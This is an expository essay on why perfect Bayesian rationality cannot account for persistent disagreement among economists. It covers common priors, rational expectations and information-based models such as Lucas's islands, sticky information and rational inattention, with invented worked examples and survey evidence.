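# Why perfect rationality cannot explain persistent disagreement among economists

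## What it means for rational economists to disagree

Economists disagree, often for decades, about questions such as how much extra government spending raises output, whether minimum wages reduce employment, and who ends up paying a tariff. They read the same journals, use the same official statistics and know each other's positions well. Yet much of economic theory describes people as ideal reasoners, and two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs and know the same facts must reach the same conclusion. If economists reasoned this way, their long disagreements would need explaining. The usual explanation is that they have different information. They may also have started from different beliefs, use different models of the economy, or not be ideal reasoners.

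### Rational agents and Bayes' rule

A *rational agent* is an idealised reasoner who holds consistent probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule and acts to get the best expected result. A firm acts as one when it weighs every possible inflation rate by its probability and picks the price with the highest expected profit. Consistency requires an agent who puts 70% on a recession to put 30% on there being none, but the definition does not rule out the 70% itself.

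An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing a given piece of evidence, and its *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards. A central-bank economist might think there is a 60% chance that a tariff will raise inflation before the first price figures arrive (her prior) and a 75% chance once they show a jump (her posterior). *Information* means everything an agent has observed, such as the price figures, but not the agent's interpretation of it, such as the opinion that the figures point to a lasting rise. *Private information* is what one agent has and another lacks, such as a retailer's knowledge of its suppliers' unpublished prices for next spring. A *model* is a person's account of how the economy works, which implies how likely each observation is. An economist who thinks importers pass tariffs on to shoppers in full expects a jump in shop prices, while a colleague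 who thinks foreign sellers absorb the cost would be surprised by it.

Bayes' rule ties these together. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a large rise in the minimum wage puts many teenagers out of work, and a new study finds no job losses. Ana starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the claim (the numbers in this example are invented). She thinks such a study would find no job losses 20% of the time if the claim were true, because of noise or a poor comparison group, and 60% of the time if it were false. Her likelihood ratio is one third, so her posterior odds are 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

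Ben has the same prior as Ana and reads the same study, but he distrusts its method. He thinks it would find no loss 40% of the time if the claim were true and 50% if it were false, so his likelihood ratio is 0.8 and he ends at 2.4 to 1, or about 71%. Carla shares Ana's view of the method but began at 9 to 1, so she ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. All three have the same information and applied the rule correctly. So a gap between two rational agents can come from the evidence they saw, the prior odds or the likelihood ratio, which depends on the model.

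### Rational expectations

Macroeconomists usually assume more than Bayesian updating, because Bayes' rule alone puts no limit on how wrong a person's model can be. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, John F. Muth (1961) proposed that people's expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". As the blog Uneasy Money points out, he was concerned only with the price in one particular market, and he was responding to the "cobweb" account of farm prices, in which farmers decide what to plant based on the last price they saw.

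His argument takes three lines of algebra. Measure everything as a deviation from its normal level. Let p be the price at harvest, pᵉ the price that farmers expected when they planted, and u the effect of the weather, which averages zero. Then:

- quantity demanded = −βp
- quantity supplied = γpᵉ + u
- setting the two equal, p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β

The price will on average be −(γ/β)pᵉ, and β and γ are positive, so farmers who expect an unusually high price plant too much and, on average, get an unusually low one. Muth noted that anyone who understood this could profit by speculating in stocks of the crop, running a farm, or selling forecasts to the farmers. The profit disappears only when the expected price equals the price that the theory predicts, which here means pᵉ = 0, the normal price.

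Rational expectations, as economists now generally use the term, is the assumption that people's forecasts match the probabilities implied by the economist's own model, given the information those people have. Models with forward-looking households and firms are still central to the field. In October 2026 Robert Hall and Michael Woodford won the Nobel Prize in economics for work in which governments and central banks can steer the economy partly by announcing their plans, according to the prize committee as quoted in the Clark Center's *Keeping Things Steady* (2026).

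Muth began from surveys of business expectations and first concluded from them that the average forecast in an industry did as well as elaborate systems of equations, "although there are considerable cross-sectional differences of opinion". His hypothesis holds that the expectations of firms with the same information tend to be scattered around the theory's prediction, and he denied that it implies they are all the same. The scatter hardly mattered for his purposes because individual errors that are not strongly correlated largely cancel out across the market. That is a fair reason to ignore disagreement when studying hog prices, but it doesn't explain why firms with the same information differ at all, which strict Bayesians with the same prior and model would not do.

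Muth also worked through a case in which some firms get market news a period later than others, so he did not require everyone to know the same things. *Full-information rational expectations* adds the requirement that everyone has the same complete information. The two are easy to confuse because a definition like the one in Frederic Mishkin's finance textbook, which Delcey compares with Muth's paper, describes optimal forecasts "using all available information", and a reader can easily take "available" to mean available to everybody. Under plain rational expectations, a Kansas farmer and a Chicago grain trader may forecast different wheat prices because the farmer has seen the fields and the trader has seen the orders. The full-information version requires them to make the same forecast, so disagreement contradicts that version but not necessarily the plain one.

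Two meanings of "limited" are confused in a similar way when the word is applied to economists. An economist with *limited information* (or bounded information) reasons perfectly but has not seen everything, while *bounded rationality* is a limit on the reasoning itself. An analyst without access to a bank's loan book has limited information; one who has the whole loan book but uses a rule of thumb, because the full calculation is too hard, is boundedly rational. Herbert Simon, the economist most associated with bounded rationality, had criticised theories built on rationality for failing to fit what people do, and Muth replied that dynamic models "do not assume enough rationality". Anyone who says that two economists disagree because they have different information sides with Muth, since this explanation still assumes that both are perfectly rational. Explaining the disagreement by imperfect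 reasoning means dropping that assumption.

### Disagreements about facts, values and words

Disagreement between economists is puzzling when it is *persistent*, meaning that they still hold different beliefs about facts after they know each other's views and have access to the same data. Two analysts who forecast different figures for a jobs report but agree once it is published do not disagree persistently. Facts here include effects, so "this tax would reduce employment" is a factual claim even when nobody can settle it.

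Rational economists can still disagree about values, because nothing in the theory of rational agents requires people to want the same things. Take the payroll tax that funds US Social Security, which exempts earnings above $184,500 a year. Whether lifting that cap would shore up the programme's finances is a factual question, but whether high earners ought to pay more is a question of values. In November 2026 the Clark Center for Global Markets, a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school that regularly polls academic economists, put the factual question to its US panel. According to its *Social Security* (2026), 96% agreed, with answers weighted by each economist's confidence, that lifting the cap without raising benefits would substantially improve the programme's finances and make it more progressive. Several of those who agreed pointed out that this would be a large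 tax rise for many households, and they could agree with the statement while still opposing the policy.

Some disagreements are only about words. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page defines the two terms the centre now uses for the size of an effect. "Measurable" means that the direction is clear, and "substantial" means that the effect is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved. Panellists can still interpret these terms differently. In one poll, the panel considered whether forcing Lisa Cook off the Federal Reserve's board would substantially raise the inflation risk premium on US government debt. David Autor of MIT explained that by "substantial" he meant a tenth of a percentage point or more. Richard Schmalensee, also of MIT, thought the word too strong, though both may have expected an increase of the same size.

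### How far economists agree

The best-known measurement comes from *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013), which uses that panel's answers to 80 questions from its early years, between September 2011 and the end of October 2012. The organisers drew equally on the top seven US economics departments and picked men and women of different generations and political leanings. Each economist responded to a statement with "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree" or "strongly disagree", and rated their confidence from one to ten.

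Only 6% of answers contradicted the consensus, and on 32 of the 80 questions none did. But Gordon and Dahl defined consensus generously, counting a question as consensual so long as nobody took the opposite side. One of their examples is a statement that the Federal Reserve's 2011 policies would add at least one percentage point to growth in 2012. Of those polled, 54% disagreed or strongly disagreed, 41% were uncertain and nobody agreed. About a quarter of all answers were "uncertain", and when Gordon and Dahl required identical answers instead, 30% departed from the most common one. Two economists who both answer "uncertain" may also differ, with one thinking a statement 35% likely to be true and the other 65%, and a poll with five options doesn't record that difference.

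The panel's widest split was over whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly boost US goods exports, with almost equal numbers agreeing, disagreeing and uncertain. The question was new, with little research behind it, and not obviously partisan. Questions with a large literature drew 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers and 8 points fewer rejections of the consensus than questions with none. Gordon and Dahl explain this in Bayesian terms, arguing that where the literature is thin, differing priors still have an important effect on posteriors.

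They also looked for rival camps and found none. Economists from the same department, or with doctorates from the same school, were no more likely to agree with each other than with anyone else. On the questions most open to a left–right split, they sorted the answers into those a free-market "Chicago" economist would give and those reflecting worries about inequality or market failure, and could not detect economists who leaned consistently one way (p = 0.70). Some individuals did dissent more often than others. However, Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy reanalysed a survey of elite economists in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* and argued that "alignment" describes the profession better than either consensus or factions. Roughly, opinions on separate questions tend to line up, but the profession doesn't split into blocs. This leaves open how far politics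 accounts for the pattern.

Surveys of the wider profession suggest that agreement has grown. Doris Geide-Stevenson and Alvaro La Parra Perez compared the answers of American Economic Association members over four decades. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The new consensus of economists is further to the left* (2022), reports more consensus on many propositions, particularly on fiscal policy and income distribution. In NABE's September *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), nearly 95% of 151 business economists did not expect US inflation to reach the Federal Reserve's 2% target before the second half of 2027. Nearly half thought monetary policy was too stimulative, a judgement that combines a forecast with a view about what the Fed should aim for.

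Other recent questions divide economists much more. In the Clark Center's *Populism* (2026), between 60% and 66% of the US and European panels agreed that populist election victories lead to a material slowdown in growth. Almost half the Americans and about a third of the Europeans thought some policies that might hold back growth were necessary to limit the further rise of populism.

Economists are even more divided over artificial intelligence, as Gordon and Dahl's account would predict for a new subject with a thin literature. In May 2026 the US panel considered whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). More of the panel took a position on pay. According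 to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*, 51% expected AI to hurt the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers and 13% did not. Chief economists in a World Economic Forum survey were more willing than the panel to take a position on jobs. In Scoop's *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience But Remain Concerned About Asset Prices*, 57% of them expected net job losses over ten years and 32% expected gains.

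Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts from 69 economists, along with AI experts, proven forecasters and members of the public. It described several scenarios for how fast AI would improve and asked what the economy would do in each. Differences between the scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). So agreeing on how good AI will become would resolve very little of the disagreement about its economic effects. The economists' doubts were mostly about later obstacles, such as shortages of power and chips, ageing populations and trade wars.

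The centre publishes the panel's comments under each economist's name, so the others can read them. Another statement in the poll that included the Cook question was that the Federal Reserve should assume US tariffs would have no measurable effect on inflation by the summer of 2026. Daron Acemoglu of MIT found it very hard to believe that they would have none. Autor thought that the data already showed inflation, which might or might not settle by then. Erik Hurst of Chicago expected the tariffs to raise the price level by that summer and then have no further effect. His colleague Anil Kashyap would have accepted the assumption if tariff policy had stopped changing. Robert Shimer, also at Chicago, thought the question badly posed, since a tariff is a tax and its effect on inflation depends on what the Fed does. None of the five relied on a fact that the others could not have looked up.

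## Why identical agents with identical information must agree

Had the five panellists been ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs and the same information, they could not have differed over tariffs. The argument for this is short:

1. A rational agent's prior and information together determine its beliefs.
2. So two rational agents with the same prior and the same information have the same beliefs.
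3. Economists who disagree about a fact do not have the same beliefs.
4. So either at least one of them is not a rational agent, or they have different priors, or they have different information.

The argument depends on the claim that identical agents with identical information must agree. This is true because, under Bayes' rule, an agent's prior and information determine its beliefs. Game theorists define a prior over *states*, which are complete descriptions of the world that settle every question the agents are unsure about, including how each piece of evidence will turn out. Information rules out some states, and the agent's posterior for a claim is the share of the remaining probability in states where the claim is true.

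Suppose the question is whether an extra dollar of government spending raises output by more than a dollar (a strong effect) or by less (a weak one). A study of towns that received federal money is about to appear, and it will find either a boom or no boom. Before it appears, an economist called Elena has this prior (the example is invented):

| | Study finds a boom | Study finds no boom |
|---|---|---|
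| Effect is strong | 30% | 20% |
| Effect is weak | 15% | 35% |

Each row adds up to 50%, so she thinks the two effects are equally likely. She also thinks a boom is twice as likely if the effect is strong (30 out of 50) as if it is weak (15 out of 50). When the study finds a boom, she drops the right-hand column, which leaves 45%. The strong effect accounts for 30% of that 45%, so her posterior probability that the effect is strong is 30/45, or 2/3. Anyone who had the same table and saw the same finding would get the same posterior.

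The table includes Elena's model as well as her opinion about the claim, so two people with the same prior in the game theorists' sense must also have the same model. The odds form of Bayes' rule separates her opinion, the prior odds, from her model, which gives the likelihood ratio. Prior odds of 1 to 1 times a likelihood ratio of 2 give odds of 2 to 1, which is again a probability of 2/3. Lipman's *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (2003) uses the same kind of calculation to define the common prior assumption, which holds when updating a single prior on each agent's own information yields that agent's beliefs.

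The two agents don't have to talk to each other, or even know that the other exists. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* distinguishes the claim that rational agents update on a common prior from the claim that they know what it is, and the numbered argument requires only that they share one. The agents don't have to be right either. Conrad and Lahiri (2024), in *Heterogeneous Expectations among Professional Forecasters*, write that rational forecasters will agree if they care about errors in the same way, know the structure of the economy and have access to the same information. But two forecasters with the same mistaken picture of the economy would also agree, so they don't need to know its true structure.

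### Changing one thing at a time

If Elena's colleague Diego has her prior, has read the study and reasons perfectly, he also arrives at a probability of 2/3. Each row of the table below changes one thing about him.

| What is different about Diego | His odds on a strong effect | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1:1 × 2 = 2:1 | 2/3 |
| He has not seen the study | 1:1 | 1/2 |
| His prior was 1/5 | 1:4 × 2 = 1:2 | 1/3 |
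| He thinks the study would find a boom just as often if the effect were weak | 1:1 × 1 = 1:1 | 1/2 |
| He counts the study twice, once in the journal and once in the newspaper | 1:1 × 2 × 2 = 4:1 | 4/5 |
| He works for a campaign against public spending and hides his view | 2:1 | 2/3, but he says "probably weak" |

The argument's conditions fail only when people have different information, start from different priors or models, reason incorrectly, or state opinions they don't hold. If Diego's prior was 1/5, for example, the study doubles his odds just as it doubles Elena's, so her odds are four times his both before and after the study.

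Two rows of the table end at 1/2, so someone who heard only that number could not tell whether Diego had missed the study or dismissed it. Sending him a copy would help only if he had missed it. Agreement doesn't reveal how someone reasoned either. If Diego had started at 1/5 and then forgotten his prior, he would have taken the study's 2 to 1 ratio as his answer and agreed with Elena by mistake. Shared priors, shared information and perfect reasoning lead to shared beliefs, but people can also share a belief without meeting those conditions.

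Insincerity belongs on the list because people observe each other's statements, not each other's beliefs. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson consider this possibility in *Are Disagreements Honest?* Two economists can also publish different forecasts even if both are honest and hold the same beliefs. Conrad and Lahiri point out that the best forecast depends on the forecaster's *loss function*, meaning how much the forecaster minds errors of each size and direction. Suppose two forecasters both think inflation is equally likely to be 2%, 3% or 4%. One minds errors in either direction equally and publishes 3%. The other advises a pension fund that loses three times as much for each point by which inflation exceeds the forecast as for each point by which it falls short, so that forecaster's best choice is 4%.

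Real disagreements are harder to sort into these types than the table makes it look. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, describes two gamblers betting on whether a die in another room shows a high number (4, 5 or 6) or a low one. Someone tells one gambler only whether the number is odd or even, and the other only whether it is prime. If the die shows 2, the gambler who hears "even" is left with 2, 4 and 6 and puts 2/3 on high. The gambler who hears "prime" is left with 2, 3 and 5 and puts 1/3 on high. Their priors are the same and only their information differs. In Lipman's example, two agents have no private information, but one has a prior of 2/3 and the other 1/3. A pollster who collected their probabilities would get the same two numbers from either pair.

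The pollster could also ask each person what the other thinks. Each of Lipman's agents knows the other's prior and can answer exactly. The gambler who heard "even" can't, because she thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the other gambler is at 1/3 and a 2/3 chance that he is at 2/3. But Lipman proved that no fixed number of such questions will always be enough to distinguish different priors from different information. For any two people with different priors who agree about which states are possible, one can construct a case with a common prior and different private information in which people would give the same answers, down to whatever depth the pollster had chosen ("what does he think that you think that he thinks?"). The two cases can be distinguished only when the opinions are common knowledge, because Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same prior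 cannot then hold different posteriors. So even a detailed survey of economists' probabilities would not by itself reveal whether they differ in their priors or in their information.

### Where the shared prior comes from

The definition of a rational agent doesn't require Elena and Diego to start from the same probabilities. The assumption that they do reached much of economics through game theory, particularly through Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). Harsanyi wanted to analyse games whose players don't know everything about each other, such as two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what its managers think the second firm's costs are, on what they think the second firm's managers think the first firm's costs are, and so on without end.

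Harsanyi replaced this endless chain of guesses with an imaginary lottery. Nature draws the two firms from a population of possible firms, which he called "types", and both firms' managers know the odds. Suppose there is a 40% chance that both firms have low costs, a 40% chance that both have high costs, and a 10% chance of each of the two mixed pairs. A manager who sees that her own costs are low then puts the chance that her rival's are also low at 80% (40/50). If her costs were high, she would put that chance at 20%. She can also work out what the rival's managers would think in either case, because they start from the same odds.

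Harsanyi described a "properly informed observer", an outsider who knows everything the players know in common and nothing any of them knows privately. A player's beliefs are the observer's probabilities, updated with that player's private information. Without private information, all the players would have the same beliefs as the observer. Harsanyi also found it convenient to treat a person's probabilities as estimates of objective frequencies that the person doesn't know. Two people who estimate the same frequency from the same facts would then seem to have little reason to disagree.

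Harsanyi's position was more cautious than the doctrine economists later named after him. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, he distinguished "consistent" games, where the players' beliefs all follow from one shared distribution, from "inconsistent" ones, where no such distribution exists. He recommended that analysts use a consistent model unless they had special reasons not to, but showed that his theory could handle both kinds. This is advice about building models, and it doesn't commit anyone to thinking that real people's beliefs always fit together in this way.

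In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) set out what he called the Harsanyi doctrine, that differences between people's probabilities should be explained by differences in their information and experience. He wrote that people who have always received exactly the same information have "no rational basis" for different probabilities.

The assumption became standard along with the rest of Harsanyi's method. According to Gul, economists before Harsanyi had to assume either no uncertainty or objective probabilities that everyone shared, so they rarely studied situations in which one person knew something that another didn't. In the 1970s George Akerlof analysed the market for used cars, Michael Spence analysed education as a signal to employers, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed insurance. Spence, Rothschild and Stiglitz worked without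 knowing Harsanyi's papers, and Gul describes Spence struggling to interpret the probabilities in his analysis. In the 1980s economists combined Harsanyi's types with Reinhard Selten's work on credible threats to rebuild the theory of how firms compete. The approach then spread to finance, international trade, labour economics and macroeconomics. Harsanyi and Selten shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics with John Nash.

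In 1987 Aumann listed auctions, insurance, bargaining, securities trading and rational expectations among the subjects whose literature took common priors for granted. He noted that the assumption is easy to make, because an author who writes *p* for "the probability", instead of giving each person a separate *p*, has already assumed a common prior. Some authors allowed for separate priors in their definitions but dropped them in their theorems. Lipman wrote in 2003 that economists used the assumption in "virtually all of game theory and information economics". It is also part of rational expectations, because if everyone's forecasts match the economist's own model, people can differ only in their information.

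Aumann asked why economists let tastes vary from person to person but not probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, had derived both separately for each individual. Aumann answered that tastes are inherently personal, whereas a probability can be biased. People criticise each other for wishful thinking, and they sensibly ask experts how likely something is, but not what they should like. This is a good reason to think that some priors are better than others, but it doesn't show that everyone should have the same one. Someone could find a prior of one in a million for a strong spending effect absurd and still think 1/5 and 1/2 both reasonable.

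His other, practical reason was that if priors can differ freely, a theory may rule out almost nothing. In Aumann's example, two players play a game in which whatever one wins, the other loses. If both play cautiously, one gains 1 and the other loses 1. But if their priors differ, both can choose riskier moves that end with one winning 9 from the other. Each thinks they have a 2/3 chance of winning, so each expects to gain 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, although their winnings must add up to zero. Models that allow this are logically consistent, but Aumann thought economists found them too inconclusive to be useful. That explains why the common-prior assumption is popular, but it has no bearing on whether economists actually share a prior.

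### Whether economists who disagree must be irrational

The numbered argument is true of ideal agents who meet its conditions. Economists who disagree are not necessarily irrational, because their priors or information may differ. A critic who called Elena or the Diego who started from 1/5 irrational would also have to assume that rationality allows only one prior. Aumann comes close to holding this, but he also says the common prior is the only part of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach itself.

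Economists have not settled whether the extra premise is true. Hanson (2006) writes that some argue that agents who all know each other to be rational must have the same prior, while others, including Gul and Morris (1995) in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, find this uncompelling. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complains that there is little real argument about this, and that some people simply declare that differing beliefs should come only from differing information.

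Hanson also considers a way to avoid the question. An agent chooses by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how much the outcome matters to it, and adding up the results. So an investor who gives a recession a 40% chance makes the same choices as one who gives it 20% but cares twice as much about what happens to her in it, provided the other numbers are adjusted to match. One can therefore describe any two people as having the same prior and different tastes. But Hanson points out that the same method also lets one describe them as having different priors. Nor does it help explain disagreement among economists, because a panellist who says that a tariff will probably raise inflation is making a claim about the tariff's effect, which is separate from how much she would mind the inflation.

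If Elena and Diego are both perfect reasoners, they reason identically, so their reasoning can't be why they disagree. Something else must differ between them. Describing a dispute as one between two perfectly rational economists therefore doesn't explain it.

Most economists would naturally attribute disagreement to differences in information, and such differences are easy to find. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, sets out the objection that people were never all in the same state of information, because from birth they receive different sensory data and filter it through different mental models of the world. This undermines the idea of a shared starting point, but it also lets a defender of shared priors attribute disagreements to differences in information. Suppose Elena lived through the inflation of the 1970s and Diego was born in 1990. They have the same spending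 study in front of them, but if information means everything a person has ever observed, their information differs. On that definition any two economists differ in information, so pointing this out doesn't explain a particular dispute until someone can name the observation that one of them has and the other lacks.

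## How differing information lets rational agents disagree

Economists have built several models that specify exactly how people's information differs. People in these models start from the same prior, understand the economy equally well and apply Bayes' rule without error, yet they hold different beliefs. These models are the strongest form of the reply that economists disagree because they have different information.

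### Lucas's separate markets

In *Expectations and the Neutrality of Money* (1972), Robert Lucas wanted to explain why output tends to rise when more money enters circulation, even though an announced doubling of everyone's money should only double prices. He didn't want to rely on people mistaking higher money prices for real gains, so everyone in his model behaves optimally but with incomplete information.

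People in this economy live for two periods. The young produce goods and sell them for money, and the old spend the money they saved. They trade in two markets that cannot communicate. The old bring the same amount of money to each, but the young are split between them at random, so one market often has more producers than the other. At the start of each period, the government gives the old a random amount of new money. Producers know how much money there was before this, but they see only the price in their own market during the current period.

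A producer who sees a high price can't tell why it is high, because the price depends only on the amount of money per producer. There may be few other producers, in which case the money she earns will buy more than usual later on and she should work more. Or there may be more money everywhere, in which case her earnings will buy no more than usual and she should work as normal.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces disagreement. Suppose the government raises the money supply by a fifth in half of all periods and leaves it unchanged in the other half. In each market, the number of producers is normal half the time, a sixth below normal a quarter of the time, and a sixth above normal a quarter of the time. This period, the government leaves the money supply unchanged, the northern market has a sixth fewer producers than normal, and the southern market has a sixth more.

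Money per producer in the north is 20% above normal. Northern producers know that this could happen in two ways:

- no new money and a sixth fewer producers, with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8
- a fifth more money and the normal number of producers, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Northern producers conclude that there is a 2/3 chance that the money supply has grown. In the south, money per producer is 14% below normal, which can happen only if the money supply has not grown, so southern producers put that chance at zero. Both groups started at 1/2 and calculated correctly. The northerners think growth is likely when it has not happened, but they could not have made a better estimate from the price they saw.

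The disagreement arises only if both the split of the young between markets and the money supply vary randomly. Lucas showed that if the young always split evenly, producers can infer the money supply exactly from the price, and if the money supply never changes, they can infer the number of producers. When both vary, producers respond to new money partly as if it were extra demand for their own goods, so output rises. A statistician studying this economy would find that inflation and output rise together, but no government could use the relationship to keep output high.

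Economists often call such markets "islands", after Edmund Phelps's 1970 image of an economy in which workers and employers can't see the wages paid elsewhere.

### How far a private signal should move a forecast

Lucas's producers see an exact price and have to work out its cause. Most later models use a simpler set-up, in which each person sees the truth plus a random error. Such an observation is called a *signal*, and its error is called *noise*. Where the prior and the noise both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, Bayes' rule becomes a weighted average:

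posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + signal precision × signal) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

*Precision* is one divided by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A precise signal gets more weight than a noisy one.

Suppose two forecasters, Farah and Georg, both expect inflation of 2% next year, with a variance of 1. This means that they see about a two-thirds chance that it will be between 1% and 3%. Farah then surveys retailers and gets an estimate of 3%. Georg surveys builders and gets 5%. The noise in each survey also has a variance of 1, so each forecaster weights the prior and the survey equally:

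- Farah: (1 × 2 + 1 × 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5%
- Georg: (1 × 2 + 1 × 5) ÷ 2 = 3.5%

Their forecasts differ by one percentage point, though neither forecaster has made a mistake. If Georg's survey had been noisier, with a variance of 3, its precision would have been 1/3 and his forecast would have been 2.75%.

Differing information causes the most disagreement when the signals are about as reliable as what people already believed. If many forecasters had Farah's prior and each ran a survey with a noise variance of 1, the standard deviation of their forecasts would be half a percentage point. If the noise variance were 0.01, it would be only a tenth of a point, because everyone would see almost the same figure. It would also be a tenth of a point if the variance were 100, because everyone would nearly ignore their survey and stay close to 2%.

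Farah and Georg would also guess wrongly about each other. Farah now expects inflation of 2.5%, so her best guess is that Georg's survey found 2.5% and that he will forecast 2.25%. By the same reasoning, Georg expects her to forecast 2.75%. Their forecasts can differ only until they share them, because each can then work out the other's survey result.

### Why published figures don't remove the difference

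In Lucas's model, everyone learns the size of the money supply one period later, so the disagreement is brief, which was a serious weakness. Woodford (2001), in *Imperfect Common Knowledge and the Effects of Monetary Policy*, recounts critics' objection that money-supply figures come out within weeks, while the effects of monetary policy last for years. In the estimates he cites, the effect of an interest-rate cut on output peaks after six quarters and is still more than a third of its peak after ten. Economists largely lost interest in such models after the early 1980s.

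The same objection applies to economists when they forecast, since they can download the official statistics the morning the figures come out. Later theorists replied that a figure can be public without everyone having taken it in.

Mankiw and Reis (2002), in *Sticky Information Versus Sticky Prices*, assumed that gathering information and deciding how to respond to it is costly, so firms do it only occasionally. Each quarter, 25% of firms, chosen at random, learn the exact state of the economy and make a new plan for their prices. The rest keep their old plans. A firm updates once a year on average, but some go much longer. If a central bank unexpectedly ends 10% annual inflation, 32% of firms will still be using plans made for that inflation after four rounds of updating, and 10% of firms will be after eight.

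Even firms that have heard the news don't expect inflation to stop at once, because they know that other firms haven't heard it. In Mankiw and Reis's simulation of this case, inflation hardly moves for the first quarter or two, and the resulting recession is deepest after six quarters. Firms that updated in the same quarter agree completely, so all the disagreement comes from differences in when firms last updated.

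There is some direct evidence that keeping up with new information is expensive. Mankiw and Reis cite a case study of a large manufacturer's price changes, in which the company spent far more on gathering information, making decisions and negotiating with customers than on printing and distributing new price lists.

The theory fits professional economists less well. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations* (2016) points out that professional forecasters don't behave as if they updated only periodically, although they may be slow to revise the parameters of their models. An economist who checks inflation every month might still estimate the effect of tariffs on shop prices using a paper she read ten years ago.

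In Woodford's model, everyone looks at total spending in the economy all the time, but each person perceives it with their own error, so the model does not need separate islands. He distinguished information that anyone could look up from information that people are actually aware of, and attributed the errors to each decision-maker's "over-burdened nervous system".

Each person updates with the same kind of weighted average as Farah and Georg, but does so every period as spending changes. Old readings go out of date, so nobody ever becomes certain. If the random change in spending each quarter is typically as large as a perception error, Woodford's formulas imply that people give their newest reading a weight of 62%. The standard deviation of estimates across people then settles at about two-thirds that of the perception errors.

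This result depends on spending continuing to change. If Farah, Georg and their colleagues were estimating something fixed, such as the average effect of past minimum-wage rises on teenage employment, they could keep adding new signals to the old ones, and after a hundred independent signals each, the spread of their estimates would fall from half a point to a tenth of a point. Noisy perception therefore better explains why economists disagree about next year's inflation than why they have disagreed about the minimum wage for decades.

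Woodford also showed that small errors can have large effects when people care about what others think. A firm that wants to keep its price in line with its competitors' has to estimate their estimates of demand, and what they believe its own estimate to be. Each firm expects the others to have reacted less than it has, just as Farah and Georg each expected the other's forecast to be closer to 2% than their own. So prices can adjust slowly even when every firm has a fairly good idea of what has happened.

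### Choosing what to notice

Christopher Sims's theory of *rational inattention* explains where such errors come from. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims 2003) assumes that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, as the engineer Claude Shannon defined capacity. It is measured in bits, like the speed of an internet connection, and the limit is on the person rather than the data.

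For normally distributed quantities, the information in a signal, in bits, is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of prior to posterior variance. Farah's survey reduced her variance from 1 to 1/2, so it gave her half a bit. If she could process at most one bit about inflation, she could reduce the variance to 1/4 and would put a weight of 3/4 on the signal. Publishing more data wouldn't help her do better, because she couldn't take it in.

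People choose how to use their capacity. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes Sims's hypothesis as one in which a decision-maker receives the signal most valuable for the decision at hand, within a limit on how much information it can carry. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review later versions in which people can pay more attention with more effort, and do so when more is at stake or the quantity is more volatile. Suppose one economist advises a supermarket chain and another advises a mortgage lender. Both have access to the same official price statistics, but the first studies food prices closely and the second studies rents. It would be a waste of effort for either to follow everything, so they may well end up with different forecasts of overall inflation.

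This makes the reply much more realistic, but it may no longer defend perfect rationality. Maćkowiak and colleagues open with Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and describe the people in these models as cognitively limited. An economist who has a figure on her screen and can't absorb it lacks processing power as well as information. She still applies Bayes' rule perfectly to whatever she does absorb, so whether she counts as a perfect reasoner depends on whether paying attention is part of reasoning.

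Mankiw and Reis ran into the same problem. They noted that most people can easily find out what the central bank is doing but find it much harder to work out what it means, and suggested that the real difficulty may be the thinking required. If so, their slow firms have the news but have not thought it through, which is bounded rationality. Lucas's producers are a clearer case of differing information, since they could not work out the price in the other market however hard they thought.

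### Why prices don't tell everyone everything

Even people who don't read the statistics might learn from market prices what others know. If Georg's builders give him good reason to expect inflation, he can sell bonds, and Farah will see from the fall in bond prices that somebody knows something. If prices conveyed everything people know, private information would soon become public.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explained why there is no equilibrium in which information is costly and prices reveal all of it. If an asset's price fully revealed what researchers had found, traders could learn just as much by looking at the price, so nobody would pay for research. But then the price would reflect no research, and a single trader who did some could make a profit, so that situation couldn't last either.

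In their own model, the asset's supply also varies at random. An uninformed trader who sees a high price can't tell whether the researchers have found good news or the asset is scarce, much as Lucas's producers can't tell new money from a shortage of competitors. Uninformed traders can therefore infer some of the researchers' information from the price, but not all of it. Traders do research until its profits just cover its cost, and informed and uninformed traders continue to hold different beliefs.

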